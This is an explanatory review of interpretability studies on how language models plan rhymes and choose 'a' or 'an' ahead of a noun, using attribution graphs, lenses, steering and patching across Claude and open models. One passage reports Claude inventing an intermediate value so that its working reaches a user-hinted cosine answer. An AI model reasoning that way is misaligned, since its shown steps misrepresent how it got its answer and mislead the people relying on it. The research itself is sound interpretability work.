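Lindsey and colleagues suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green" at one token position at a time. This had an effect only at the newline, which identified it as the planning site. The injection is therefore unlikely to be just pushing "green" into the output wherever it is applied. The result also fits the graph, in which the features for the planned word are active only at the newline and influence the end of the line from there.

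The researchers then injected "rabbit" and "green" into a random sample of 25 poems. The line ended with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Claude's second line ended in "night" when nothing was injected. With "green" injected, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", and with "rabbit" injected, "Illuminating the path of a lone white rabbit".

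If the researchers tried each word once in each poem, 70 per cent is 35 lines out of 50, so the true rate could easily be ten percentage points higher or lower. Still, the injection almost certainly caused most of the new endings, because few of these poems would otherwise have ended in either word. One published success ends in "hare" rather than "rabbit", so the feature may represent the animal as much as the exact word.

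The 70 per cent figure measures how well an artificial plan works, not how often Claude makes its own plans. The researchers found features for the planned word in about half of the poems, which is the closest available estimate of how often Claude plans. That estimate may be too low because the transcoder can lack features.

### How the rhyme shapes the words before it

Hanna and Ameisen would not count an early choice of rhyme as planning unless the model used it to write the rest of the line. To check whether Claude 3.5 Haiku does this, Lindsey and colleagues traced a second graph, for the word "like" in "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

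The "rabbit" features at the newline contribute to this word too. They activate features that are normally active before comparisons such as "like a", and a comparison is a natural way to link a man's hunger to a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features, Claude replaced the comparison with wording that suited "habit".

The researchers then repeated the interventions and let Claude rewrite the whole second line, drawing 500 samples for each experiment to estimate how often each final word occurred. Claude changed the structure of the line to suit the new ending, as it also did in the 25 poems, although some of those lines are strained. After a first line about boxes of books, injecting "rabbit" led Claude to write about stories that make pages "hop and bounce like a rabbit".

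In most of the published examples from the 25 poems, the first word of the line also changed. Resampling alone could explain some of these changes. But if the planned word affects the first word, the features at the newline help with the next prediction as well as a distant one. In Wu and colleagues' terms, the features would then be partly breadcrumbs and not purely pre-caching.

Lindsey and colleagues also found Claude working backwards from a goal outside poetry. When the model has to calculate the cosine of a large number, which it cannot easily do, and the user hints at the answer, it sometimes invents an intermediate value so that the remaining steps lead to the hinted answer. Here the goal comes from the prompt, whereas in the couplet the model has to find a suitable ending itself.

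### Limits of the evidence

Attribution graphs worked well on about a quarter of prompts, and the couplet is one of them. Lindsey and colleagues call these cases existence proofs and "undoubtedly a biased sample". Even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does.

Part of each graph is unexplained because the transcoder does not reproduce Claude's activations exactly. The researchers add the differences to the graph as error nodes. Nobody can interpret these nodes, so any part of the rhyme computation that passes through one remains unknown.

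The graph is computed with attention held fixed, so it shows that features at the newline influence the last word, but not what makes the last position attend to the newline. The model can't carry out the plan without that attention step.

People have to interpret the features and decide which belong together. Anthropic estimates that this takes a few hours for each circuit, even when the prompt has only tens of words, so a survey of hundreds of poems would take a great deal of work. The researchers chose their labels and groups before measuring the interventions' effects, so they could not adjust the groups to fit the results.

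The experiment does not show how large a model must be to plan a rhyme. Anthropic has not published the size of Claude 3.5 Haiku, and a model that is lightweight for a commercial developer may still be large by academic standards. The researchers found that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model, but they report no such comparison for poems. They list as open questions whether planning emerges gradually or abruptly with size or during training, and whether this depends on the type of planning.

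### A planned rhyme in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, found a planned rhyme in a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They used the Jacobian lens, which does not need a transcoder. For each layer ℓ, they calculate a matrix:

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t, over all t′ ≥ t

Here h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream at the final layer, at the same position or a later one. The derivative measures how much a small change in the first would alter the second. The researchers average it over positions and over 1,000 samples of ordinary text. They then read an activation as they would with the logit lens, but multiply it by this matrix first:

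lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

As in the logit lens, norm is the rescaling step and W_U is the output matrix. Because the average includes later positions, the lens can show a word that the activation makes more likely further on in the text, such as a rhyme.

In their example, the first line of a couplet is "The soldier marched into the night". At the start of the second line, the lens shows "fight", and the model completes the couplet with "Prepared to face the coming fight." Each word in the lens corresponds to a direction in the activations. The researchers exchanged the amounts of the "fight" and "light" directions:

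h_new = h + V(σ(c) − c)

The columns of V are the two directions, c contains the amount of each in the activation h, and σ swaps the two amounts. The rest of the activation stays the same. After the swap, the model wrote "morning" instead of "coming" and ended the line with "light".

The change from "coming" to "morning" is better evidence of planning than the change in the last word. The researchers made the swap at every token position, so the swap just before the last word could have changed that word directly. But "morning" was not one of the swapped words, and the model chose it because it leads naturally to "light". The experiment did not test positions separately, so unlike the one on Claude 3.5 Haiku, it does not identify a planning site.

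Gurnee and colleagues also compared the Jacobian lens with older lenses on six sets of prompts in which the model has to form a concept that appears in neither the prompt nor the next token. One set was poetry, where they applied the lenses at the line break. The Jacobian lens recovered the expected words substantially better than the logit lens. The tuned lens recovered almost nothing, probably because it tends to show the next token, which here was only a newline. These scores suggest that the soldier couplet is not an isolated case, but they do not measure how often the model plans.

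### Unspoken steps in newer Claude models

The same kind of swap works on two-hop questions. For a prompt about how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the lens shows "spider" in the middle layers. Replacing "spider" with "ant" changes the model's answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 two-hop prompts, swaps produced the intended answer in 54 per cent of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

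If each prompt was run once, the gap between Haiku 4.5 and the two larger models would be only eight answers. Such a small gap is weak evidence that larger models rely more on the hidden step, especially since the lens may fit Haiku 4.5 less well.

The "spider" direction might also contain some of the answer "8", so swapping it could change the answer without a second lookup. To check, Gurnee and colleagues swapped the answers directly and compared the layers at which the two kinds of swap took effect. In Sonnet 4.5, swapping the intermediate concept took effect about 17 per cent earlier than swapping the answer, so the model seems to use the animal before it has computed the number of legs.

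Opus 4.5 can also do several steps of arithmetic in one pass. It completes "( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" with 49. In the lens, 21 reaches the top rank around 71 per cent of the way through the layers, 42 about eight percentage points later, and 49 only in the final layers. Activation patching confirmed that the model depends on these intermediate results at the same depths.

A model can do a calculation unrelated to what it is writing. The researchers told Sonnet 4.5 to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. When the model was partway through the word "crookedly", the lens showed "nine" and then, in later layers, "seven".

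To measure how much the model relies on such representations, the researchers removed the ten strongest word directions at each position across a band of layers, sparing words that were among the model's most likely next tokens. The most extensive removal reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to near zero and made Sonnet 4.5's sonnets much worse than those of the unaltered Haiku 4.5. Its scores on multiple-choice knowledge questions hardly changed. On school mathematics problems, removing the directions did much less damage when the model could write out its reasoning, presumably because it no longer had to hold the intermediate results in its activations.

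The lens misses some of the information that shapes later text. When Sonnet 4.5 continued a passage with lines of fixed width, it broke its own lines in roughly the right places, which requires tracking how many characters it has written. No such count appeared in the lens, and swapping the directions that represent numbers did not move the line breaks. The lens can also miss a planned word of several tokens. A readout without a planned rhyme is therefore weak evidence that the model has no plan.

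Gurnee and colleagues worked mainly with finished production models "of considerable size". They do not know how these representations change as models grow, or whether smaller models have fewer of them, less reliable ones or none.

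## Choosing "a" or "an" for a noun still to come

A model that writes "an accountant" has to choose "an" before it writes "accountant". The right article depends on the first sound of the next word, so the model needs some information about that word in advance. This makes article choice a very simple test of planning, because the model only has to plan one word ahead.

An early blog post, *We found an neuron in GPT-2*, describes a single neuron in GPT-2 Large that is crucial for predicting "an", but doesn't fully explain how the model determines when to use "an". The researchers first tried the smallest GPT-2 but gave up on it because they could hardly find a prompt that made it write "an". Hanna and Ameisen later traced the choice between "a" and "an" in newer models of several sizes.

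### Two conditions for planning

Suppose a model has read n tokens. Hanna and Ameisen say that it is planning only if it has an internal representation that meets two conditions:

- Forward planning: the representation causes the model to write a particular word or concept at position n + k, where k is greater than 1.
- Backward planning: the same representation causes the model to write a context that suits that word or concept.

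They illustrate the difference with the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin". A model may already represent Austin when it reads "Texas". If removing that representation stops the model from writing "Austin" two tokens later, the model meets the first condition. It meets the second only if the Austin representation also helps cause the word "is". That is unlikely, because a model can predict "is" without knowing which city is the capital. Looking up an answer early is therefore not enough to count as planning.

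In "an accountant", the choice of "an" depends on the planned word. Wu and colleagues would probably call an early representation of "accountant" a breadcrumb, since it helps the model predict the next token. Hanna and Ameisen count it as a plan, because their definition doesn't exclude representations that help with the next token.

### From "accountant" to "an"

In the main example, Qwen-3 14B receives the prompt "Someone who studies living organisms is a biologist. Someone who handles financial records is" and continues with "an". The prompt includes the biologist sentence as an example of the pattern because, without one, the models often continued with something other than an article.

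In the attribution graph, the description activates features for accounting. These activate features that promote "accountant" or its first letters, which then activate features that raise the probability of "an". All this happens before the model has written either word.

The accounting features seem to represent accountants in general and are not specific to planning. When Hanna and Ameisen amplified such features in the middle of unrelated children's stories, the models often wrote the corresponding noun, which is evidence for the first condition. For the second condition, they had to show that the features also affect the choice of "a" or "an".

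### How the choice improves with size

Hanna and Ameisen built three sets of sentences in which a short grammatical word has to agree with a later one:

| Task | What the example sentence is about | Planned word | Word that must agree with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| a/an | the job of a person who looks after financial records | accountant | an |
| is/are | how many dogs remain when four out of five have gone | 1 | is |
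| el/la | a sea animal with eight tentacles, described in Spanish | pulpo (octopus) | el |

In Spanish, the noun's grammatical gender decides between the two words for "the".

Of the 458 nouns in the article task, 353 take "a" and 105 take "an". A model that always wrote "a" would be right 77 per cent of the time, so the researchers report accuracy separately for each article. All the models were right on more than 80 per cent of the "a" nouns. The models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion parameters always chose "a", so they got every "an" noun wrong. Accuracy on the "an" nouns rose through the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models and passed 80 per cent at 14 billion.

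Results on the is/are task follow a similar pattern, but accuracy improves at smaller model sizes. Every model could produce "are", the more common answer. When the answer was "is", the two smallest models failed, the 4-billion-parameter model did slightly worse than chance, and the models with 8 billion or more parameters were always right. On the Spanish task, accuracy on "la" improved with size but never exceeded 60 per cent. The researchers found few features for the planned nouns in that task and suggest that Qwen-3's Spanish may be too weak.

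Instruction tuning mattered as well as size. It made the models slightly worse at choosing the article but much better at choosing "is", even though the base models could already work out the number. Hanna and Ameisen attribute this difference to training data, because article choice resembles ordinary text, while the is/are task involves arithmetic, which instruction tuning emphasizes more.

### Removing and amplifying the plan

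To test the circuit, the researchers automatically selected features that were active at the final "is" and either promoted the planned noun or responded mainly to text containing it. They set these features' activations to zero in examples the model had answered correctly and multiplied them by five in examples it had got wrong.

Setting the features to zero made "an" less likely where it was correct, and amplifying them made it much more likely. Neither change had much effect on examples where "a" was correct. Removing randomly chosen features only occasionally reduced accuracy, and amplifying them did not improve it.

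The asymmetry probably arises because the models write "a" by default. A model that has lost its representation of "accountant" falls back on "a" and gets the article wrong. Losing the representation of "therapist" causes no such error, because "a" is already correct. The planned word matters mainly when the article should be "an", so the experiment gives little evidence that the models use a plan when they write "a".

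The accounting features could also have favoured "an" by coincidence. Each feature adds a direction to the residual stream, and the direction for accounting might resemble the output direction for "an". To choose "an", the model would then need only a general tendency to write some article at that point. To check this, Hanna and Ameisen changed the planning features while holding all other features fixed, which left only the direct effect on the output.

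The effects were much weaker, and amplification now reduced accuracy as often as it improved it. The planning features therefore seem to act largely through the article features that come after them. This is consistent with the results from the children's stories, where amplifying a noun's features often produced the noun but seldom an article followed by the noun. The model may not have been about to write an article in those stories.

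Chinese measure words provide a test with more than two options. A Chinese noun that follows a number needs a measure word, like "loaf" in "three loaves of bread", and the right one depends on the noun. Using ten sentences, the researchers replaced the planning features of one sentence with those of another. The share of swaps that produced the expected measure word rose with model size, from 20 to 52 per cent. The direct effect alone was about half as large, perhaps because some measure words are close in meaning to their nouns. Ten sentences are too few for precise estimates, but the result makes it less likely that the mechanism is specific to English articles.

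### Why the middle-sized models often fail

Hanna and Ameisen call the circuits in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models nascent, meaning the parts exist but do not work reliably. These models had many planning features active when they correctly wrote "an", and far fewer when they wrongly wrote "a". The two smallest models seldom had any active, while the 14-billion-parameter model had many even when it made a mistake.

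Amplifying the active planning features also corrected many of the middle-sized models' errors. This suggests that these models already connect the noun to the article but often don't activate the noun strongly enough.

The smaller models made these errors even though they were able to do the task. In the is/are test, the researchers supplied the verb and asked for the number. Every model gave the right number after the correct verb, and the smaller models also gave it after the wrong verb, writing phrases such as "there are 1 dog". They could do the subtraction but did not use the result to choose the verb. Likewise, even the smallest models named the intended noun in more than 60 per cent of cases once they had the correct article. They may identify the noun only after the article is in place, one token too late to guide the choice of article.

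The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models behaved differently when given the wrong verb. Their accuracy fell sharply, and they tended to write "1" after an incorrect "is". Larger models seem more sensitive to agreement in both directions, adjusting the number to match the verb as well as the verb to match the number, though the researchers are unsure why.

### Is "an accountant" a single memorised unit?

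A model might treat "an accountant" as one long word of two or more tokens. Writing "an" would then be like writing the first syllable of a familiar word and would need no planning. Hanna and Ameisen reply that the models also plan in sentences such as "there is 1 dog left", where the model is much less likely to have stored the phrase as a unit. This reply is reasonable, although "is 1" is short and must occur fairly often in training text.

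Made-up words offer a more direct test, because a model cannot have memorised which article goes with a word it has never seen. Kim and Lee (2026), in *How Do Language Models Represent and Use Phonological Information for Allomorph Selection?*, ran such a test on three models from different families with 1 to 3 billion parameters. They first looked for a direction in the models' token vectors that separates words starting with a vowel sound from those starting with a consonant sound. They fitted it only on words whose spelling matches their sound, such as "apple" and "banana". It correctly classified at least 95 per cent of the exceptions in each model, including "hour" and "university".

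Next, they created 500 artificial tokens with vectors similar to those of real words. They removed each token's component along d and added back a chosen amount α:

z(α) = z̃ + αd

Here z̃ is the artificial vector without its sound component. They put the token into a Chinese sentence and asked the models to translate it into English, which required choosing an article. As α rose from the average for consonant words to the average for vowel words, the models switched from "a" to "an". The models preferred "an" less strongly than "a", as one would expect if "a" is the default.

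The models must therefore have some general rule linking sound to article, in addition to anything they have memorised. But the artificial word was already in the prompt, so this experiment does not show that a model can anticipate a noun it has yet to choose.

Kim and Lee used Wikipedia passages and adapted the Future Lens method. They trained a linear map to predict the word after an article from the activation just before the article. In the late layers, the correct word was among the map's top five predictions in about 90 per cent of cases, well above the rate for randomly chosen positions. They then used the map to translate the sound direction back to the position before the article. Changing the activation along the translated direction reversed the choice of article in 84 to 90 per cent of cases at the best layer. The figure for Llama 3.3 70B was 86 per cent.

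These high figures are compatible with the failure of the smallest Qwen models, because Kim and Lee kept only passages where the model already predicted both the article and the following word correctly. Their results therefore describe how the choice works when it succeeds. The direction of cause and effect is also in some doubt. Steering worked only in the final layers, where the article may already be decided, and the map could have learned that "an" implies a vowel. However, the forecast becomes readable in layers before those where steering works, which fits the researchers' account that the word comes first.

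### Evidence from 23 open models

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, found signs of the same kind of planning in models as small as 1 billion parameters. They tested 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with up to 32 billion parameters. They paired nouns that take different articles, such as "eye" and "heart", and wrote questions that suggested each answer. They then calculated a steering vector from the average difference in activations between the two sets of questions, multiplied it by 1.5, and added it at a single token near the end of a new question.

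Steering a model from "eye" towards "heart" made it answer "heart" more often, though less often than it did when the question itself suggested "heart". Steering also made "a" more common and "an" less common. The articles shifted in the expected direction in all 23 models.

This result weakens the claim that planning appears only in large models, but the two studies measure different things. Maar and colleagues count a small shift in the frequency of "an" as an effect, whereas the smallest Qwen models in the other study could have leaned slightly towards "an" and still always chosen "a". The steering vector may also carry information about the article itself, because the two nouns in every pair take different articles. Most plausibly, small models have a weak form of the mechanism, which becomes strong enough to determine the article in larger models.

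Maar and colleagues also tried to separate steering's effect on the verb from its effect on the answer in Gemma-3-27B. One question says that there were 7 keys and 4 were lost, and asks how many are left. Steering towards the answer "1" made the model write "is" in 93 per cent of its completions and "1" in 58 per cent. When the researchers supplied "is" instead of steering, the model never wrote "1", so the steering must have changed the planned number as well as the verb. The effect was unusually strong for this question. Across the test questions with the answer 3, steering changed the answer to 1 only 9 per cent of the time.

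### Short phrases in prose

An article is a single word, so these tasks cannot show whether a model prepares a longer phrase. When writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, Qwen-3 models rarely planned far ahead, but some of their circuits contained a feature for a specific word shortly before the model wrote it. For example, a "say night" feature was active before the model completed the phrase "in the night". Hanna and Ameisen tested whether such features could make a model prepare for a word in ordinary prose.

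They took fragments of 5 to 15 tokens from simple children's stories and multiplied the features' original activations by three, five or seven. They counted a continuation as a success if the word appeared, the text up to that point was coherent, and the preceding words had changed to suit it. Claude helped judge coherence, and the researchers assessed the changes in wording by hand.

In one story, the model originally wrote that a girl saw a cat and started to follow it. With the "night" feature amplified, it wrote that she saw a cat "in the night". Amplifying a "dream" feature produced phrases such as "had a recurring dream". Larger models wrote the intended word more often and were more likely to adapt the wording. But even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10 per cent of continuations met all three criteria. Steering too strongly could make a model repeat the word or insert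 it where it did not fit.

Hanna and Ameisen suspect that these features work by promoting familiar sequences that end in the chosen word, though they describe their uncertainty as rather high. If they are right, the objection about memorised units is stronger here than in the article task, because "in the night" is a stock phrase. The same doubt applies to "a recurring dream".

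## Rhyme planning in open models from 0.6 to 70 billion parameters

Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhyme at the newline that ends the first line of a couplet. Three 2026 studies looked for similar planning in open models. Hanna and Ameisen traced circuits in Qwen-3 models, Ma and Rui compared probing with patching in 14 models from three families, and Maar and colleagues steered 23 models. In all three studies, changing activations at the end of the first line could change the rhyme. But their findings differ on how far models prepare for the rhyme, and very few of the models use the newline as Claude does.

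A model can rhyme without planning. After a line that ends in "night", it could write most of the next line without regard to the rhyme, then use "night" to select "light" at the end. A model that plans would select "light", or at least its sound, early enough to choose words that lead up to it. Changing the activations at "night" would alter the rhyme in both cases, so researchers also have to examine the words between "night" and the rhyme.

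### Looking back near the end of the line

Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 32B write 985 first lines on 43 topics, so that the models being tested could not complete famous couplets from memory. Each model then wrote a second line, and the researchers checked the rhyme with a pronouncing dictionary. Accuracy generally rose with size and reached about 60 per cent at 14 billion parameters, or 80 per cent if words that share only a vowel count as rhymes. After "Whispers of dread in the quietest breath", the 14-billion-parameter model ended its line with "death", and the 8-billion-parameter model ended its line with "tread", which shares only the vowel.

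The researchers traced up to 100 successful couplets per model. In one, the first line is "Fury burns where calm once stayed" and the 14-billion-parameter model continues with "Hope flickers where the shadows laid". The circuit in the larger models works as follows:

1. At the end of the first line, some features mark the end of a line of poetry and others represent the rhyme sound.
2. The model begins the second line with little planning.
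3. Towards the end of that line, "near end of line" features become active. They direct attention back to the end of the first line, which the end-of-line features mark.
4. Attention brings the rhyme sound into the second line, where rhyme features stay active until the model writes "laid".
5. End-of-line features become active again, and the model ends the line.

Attribution graphs can't show why the model looks back, so Hanna and Ameisen tested this step by changing the features. When they multiplied the "near end of line" features by five early in the second line, all but the smallest model rhymed more than two tokens sooner than usual. Some wrote several rhymes in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Multiplying the same features by −5 made these models rhyme less than 20 per cent of the time on couplets they had originally completed correctly. Multiplying the end-of-line features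 in the first line by −5 reduced rhyming about as much, although the text remained fluent.

In a narrower test, the researchers redirected the attention of the five heads that depended most on the "near end of line" features. Rhyming accuracy fell well below its original level but stayed 20 to 30 percentage points higher than when they reversed the features themselves. Other heads probably carry some of the rhyme information too.

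### Forward planning without a prepared line

To test whether the rhyme features act as a plan, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied them by −3 at the end of the first line and added the rhyme features of another couplet there, at seven times their original strength. The 8- and 14-billion-parameter models then used the new rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases, or up to 60 per cent if a shared vowel counted as a rhyme. The effect is substantial, since even without steering the larger model rhymed only about 60 per cent of the time. This result meets the researchers' first condition for planning, that an early representation causes the later word.

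Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. In these two models, steered lines diverged from the originals earlier than lines resampled without steering. To test whether the changed words suited the new rhyme better, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from both the original and the steered line, then had the steered model complete each one. The model produced the new rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the changed words didn't seem to make it more likely.

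When the models completed the steered lines with steering turned off, they used the original rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time, so a line steered toward one rhyme could usually end with another. They used the original rhyme almost every time when completing the original lines, though this figure is inflated because the experiment included only couplets that the models had rhymed correctly.

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the Qwen-3 models plan forward but show no strong backward planning in couplets. Their test for backward planning was demanding because the steered rhyme was still available when the model chose the last word. A model that rhymes well may find a suitable word after almost any line, which would hide a small benefit from the line's wording. The larger models' results still leaned slightly in the direction expected from backward planning.

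### A test without the first line

Maar and colleagues used a test that can detect weaker preparation. They had Claude write 105 first lines for each of ten rhyme families, such as words that rhyme with "light". They used 85 of these lines to calculate steering vectors, as they had with questions in their article experiment, and kept 20 for testing. They added a vector at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline, and sampled 50 second lines for each test prompt. They then measured how often the model used the original rhyme without steering and the new rhyme with steering.

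A third measure, the regeneration rate, tests whether the words before the rhyme favour it. In one example, the first line ends in "brick" and the second is "And stood for years, enduring every trick". The researchers delete the first line and the word "trick", then have the model complete what remains. If it produces a word that rhymes with "brick" more often than chance, the remaining words must favour that rhyme.

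The regeneration rate was above chance in all 23 models. Steering at the last word made most models use the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed. Steered lines also had regeneration rates close to those of unsteered lines. For example, Gemma2 9B followed a line about a bird's wing with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal in models of 1 billion parameters or more.

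The two tests measure different things, so this result does not necessarily contradict Hanna and Ameisen. With the first line removed, even a slight preference for the rhyme raises the regeneration rate. That preference can also arise very late in the line. In the example, "golden" makes "light" more likely, but a model could choose "golden" by planning only one word ahead.

The regeneration rate may also partly reflect the subject of the couplet. A first line that ends in "night" is likely to be about darkness, and a second line on the same subject may end in "light" even if the model hasn't planned the rhyme. This is less of a problem for the steered results, because the first line stays the same while the rhyme changes. But a steering vector may encode some of the meaning of the words used to calculate it, as well as their sound.

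### Rhyme information at the newline

Ma and Rui asked whether models store the coming rhyme at the newline and whether they use the information stored there. To answer the first question, they compared how well probes could predict the rhyme word from the newline and from the first token of the second line. A large gap suggests that the newline has a special role rather than just carrying information that is available everywhere.

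The gap grew with size in all three families. In Gemma-3, it rose from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, it was indistinguishable from zero in models of up to 8 billion parameters but clear in the largest model of each family.

Patching gave different results. Ma and Rui used five pairs of prompts that differ only in the last word of the first line, such as "doom" and "dread". For each layer and position, they sampled 20 lines per pair, 100 in total. In one successful case, a patch from the "dread" run made the line after "doom" end in "bed".

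In Gemma-3-27B, which has 62 layers, patching the last word had a strong effect in the early layers that dropped sharply around layer 30. Patching the newline began to work at about the same depth and was most effective at layer 33, where it switched 63 per cent of lines to the other rhyme (95 per cent confidence interval: 48 to 78 per cent). Ma and Rui call this change a handoff. Up to about layer 30, the model's choice of rhyme depends on information at the last word, and after that mainly on information at the newline.

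They found no handoff in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B, where patching the last word worked at every layer.

Ma and Rui also patched all layers of one token at once. The table shows the percentage of lines that switched to the other rhyme.

| Model | Last word patched | Newline patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1 | 7 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15 | 2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 42 | 7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 53 | 2 |
| Qwen3 14B | 63 | 7 |
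| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37 | 1 |
| Gemma-3 4B | 78 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85 | 67 |
| Llama-3 1B | 59 | 2 |
| Llama-3 3B | 87 | 0 |
| Llama-3 8B | 79 | 0 |
| Llama-3 70B | 75 | 2 |

The rise from 1 to 76 per cent in Qwen3 may reflect better rhyming rather than more planning. For the tokens that follow, patching the last word at every layer is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt. Any model that rhymes well should change its rhyme in response, even if it uses the patched word only when it reaches the end of the next line.

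The newline figures are better evidence of planning, because the newline is the same in both prompts and only what the model has stored there can differ. When Ma and Rui patched the newline, three Qwen3 models switched rhyme in 7 per cent of lines, but this rate doesn't increase with model size. Some of those lines may have used the other rhyme by chance.

### The attention heads behind the handoff

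Attention has to carry rhyme information from the last word to the newline. Ma and Rui ranked the attention heads in layers 27 to 45 of Gemma-3-27B by how strongly they attend from the newline to that word. Three heads direct about 95 per cent or more of their attention there. Replacing the outputs of the top three heads together had almost no effect, but replacing those of the top five, which are in layers 28 and 30, switched the rhyme in 46 per cent of lines.

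To isolate the route through these five heads, the researchers changed only the activation at the last word and recorded the heads' outputs at the newline. They then inserted those outputs into an otherwise unchanged run, and 57 per cent of lines switched rhyme, which is 90 per cent of the effect of replacing the whole activation at the best layer. Patching randomly chosen heads or the MLPs at the newline had no effect. Patching the 15 highest-ranked heads changed the rhyme in only 32 per cent of lines.

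Maar and colleagues studied how attention in Gemma2 9B carries the rhyme from the end of the first line into the second. Two heads, in layers 30 and 31, attend to both the first line's last word and the newline. For four couplets in which steering changed the model's preferred wording in the second line, the researchers copied these two heads' outputs from a steered run into an unsteered one. This reproduced 59 to 93 per cent of the steering's effect on the model's scores.

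Throughout the second line, the two heads attend to the end of the first, but they usually affect word choice only when the second line is near its end. The circuit in Qwen-3 has similar timing. Gemma2 9B may therefore store the rhyme early but make little use of it until the line is nearly over.

Gemma-3-27B can also get the rhyme from either the newline or the last word. The model still rhymed and planned well when Maar and colleagues blocked attention to one of these tokens, but not when they blocked both. Its regeneration rate was highest with both tokens available, so each seems to contribute to the wording of the line.

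### Gemma2 9B and still smaller models

Maar and colleagues could steer the rhyme in every model at the last word of the first line. Steering at the newline had a strong effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma-3-27B, in both the base and instruction-tuned versions. Ma and Rui also found that Gemma-3-27B uses the newline, while Qwen3 and Llama-3 models do not. Near the end of the second line, Hanna and Ameisen's Qwen-3 circuit likewise takes the rhyme from the end of the first.

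The result for Gemma 2 9B weakens Ma and Rui's suggestion that a newline planning site depends on a particular model scale, because Gemma-3-12B is larger and newer, yet patching its newline never changed the rhyme. The result doesn't contradict their measurements, since they did not test Gemma 2.

Individual features support the steering result. Maar and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder-like tool that breaks activations into features, and found a feature in Gemma2 9B for words that rhyme with "night". It tends to be active at the last word of a first line with that rhyme and at the following newline. It is not active at the newline after the second line, when the rhyme is complete. A similar feature in Llama 3.1 8B responds to the words but not to the newline.

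Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, looked for signs that four small models plan their rhymes at the newline: Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and the two smallest Qwen-3 models. Patching the newline at every layer produced the other rhyme in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching. In a separate experiment, Jacopin injected features for a rhyme word at the newline. In 703 of 720 samples, the model began the line with that word, and the rhyme at the end did not change.

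An earlier paper by the same researcher, *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026), had reported a planning site like Claude's in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. According to a correction added in July, the intervention worked at the last token of the prompt, not at the newline. These prompts ended just before the rhyme word, so the injected features could influence the next token directly. An intervention that works at only one position therefore shows planning only if that position comes well before the word it affects.

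Together, these results suggest that a newline site appears between 2 and 9 billion parameters in Gemma 2 and between 12 and 27 billion in Gemma 3. These estimates are rough because the evidence comes from different methods.

### Why Gemma-3-27B but not Llama-3.1-70B?

Neither depth nor width explains the difference. Llama-3.1-70B has 80 layers and Qwen3-32B has 64, while Gemma-3-27B has 62. Llama's residual stream is also wider than Gemma's, with 8,192 numbers per token compared with 5,376. Some other feature of the Gemma architecture may help, but it could be at most part of the explanation, because the smaller Gemma-3 models have no newline site.

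Tokenisation is another possible explanation, because Gemma treats a comma and the newline after it as two tokens, while Qwen and Llama combine them into one. The first line of Ma and Rui's prompts ends in a comma, so only Gemma had a separate newline token. But Gemma-3 models with 1 to 12 billion parameters also split the comma and newline, and they don't use the newline. The prompts that Maar and colleagues print have no comma at the end of the first line, so the combined token cannot occur in them, yet Qwen and Llama still showed no pronounced newline effect.

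In Maar and colleagues' data, Gemma also stores more rhyme words as single tokens (72 per cent for Gemma 2 and 67 per cent for Gemma 3) than Llama and Qwen do (51 per cent). The results of their main rhyming and regeneration measurements hardly changed when they repeated them using only first lines that ended in single-token words.

Training differences are harder to rule out. The site probably forms during pretraining rather than instruction tuning, because the base versions of both Gemma models respond to newline steering. None of the studies compares the pretraining data or methods of the three families. The site might also vary between training runs of the same model, which would help explain why Gemma2 9B has one and Gemma-3-12B does not.

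The 63 per cent figure is imprecise because the patching experiment used only five prompt pairs, and their rates at layer 33 ranged from 40 to 90 per cent. Chance is still unlikely to explain the difference between models, since patching all layers changed 67 of 100 lines in Gemma-3-27B and only 2 of 100 in Llama-3.1-70B. When Ma and Rui repeated the comparison with steering vectors for ten rhyme families, newline steering succeeded 85 to 95 per cent of the time between layers 30 and 40 of Gemma-3-27B, but still had no clear effect in the other two models.

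Maar and colleagues have not confirmed the 70-billion-parameter result. An early description of their project on the funding site Manifund lists Llama 3.3 70B among the planned models, but the largest model in the published study has 32 billion parameters.

Llama could also have a plan at the newline that patching does not detect. After a patch, the newline promotes one rhyme while the last word still promotes the other, and the model may use the last word. Blocking attention to the last word, as Maar and colleagues did in Gemma-3-27B, would show whether Llama can rhyme using the newline alone. None of the three studies reports this test on Llama.

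### What "emerges with scale" means for rhymes

Larger models generally rhyme more reliably, and their newline activations contain more information about the coming rhyme. Within Qwen-3, larger models also respond better to steering towards a new rhyme. Maar and colleagues found that their planning measures generally improved with size and instruction tuning. These measures were closely related to how well the models rhymed, so part of the improvement may reflect better rhyming rather than more planning.

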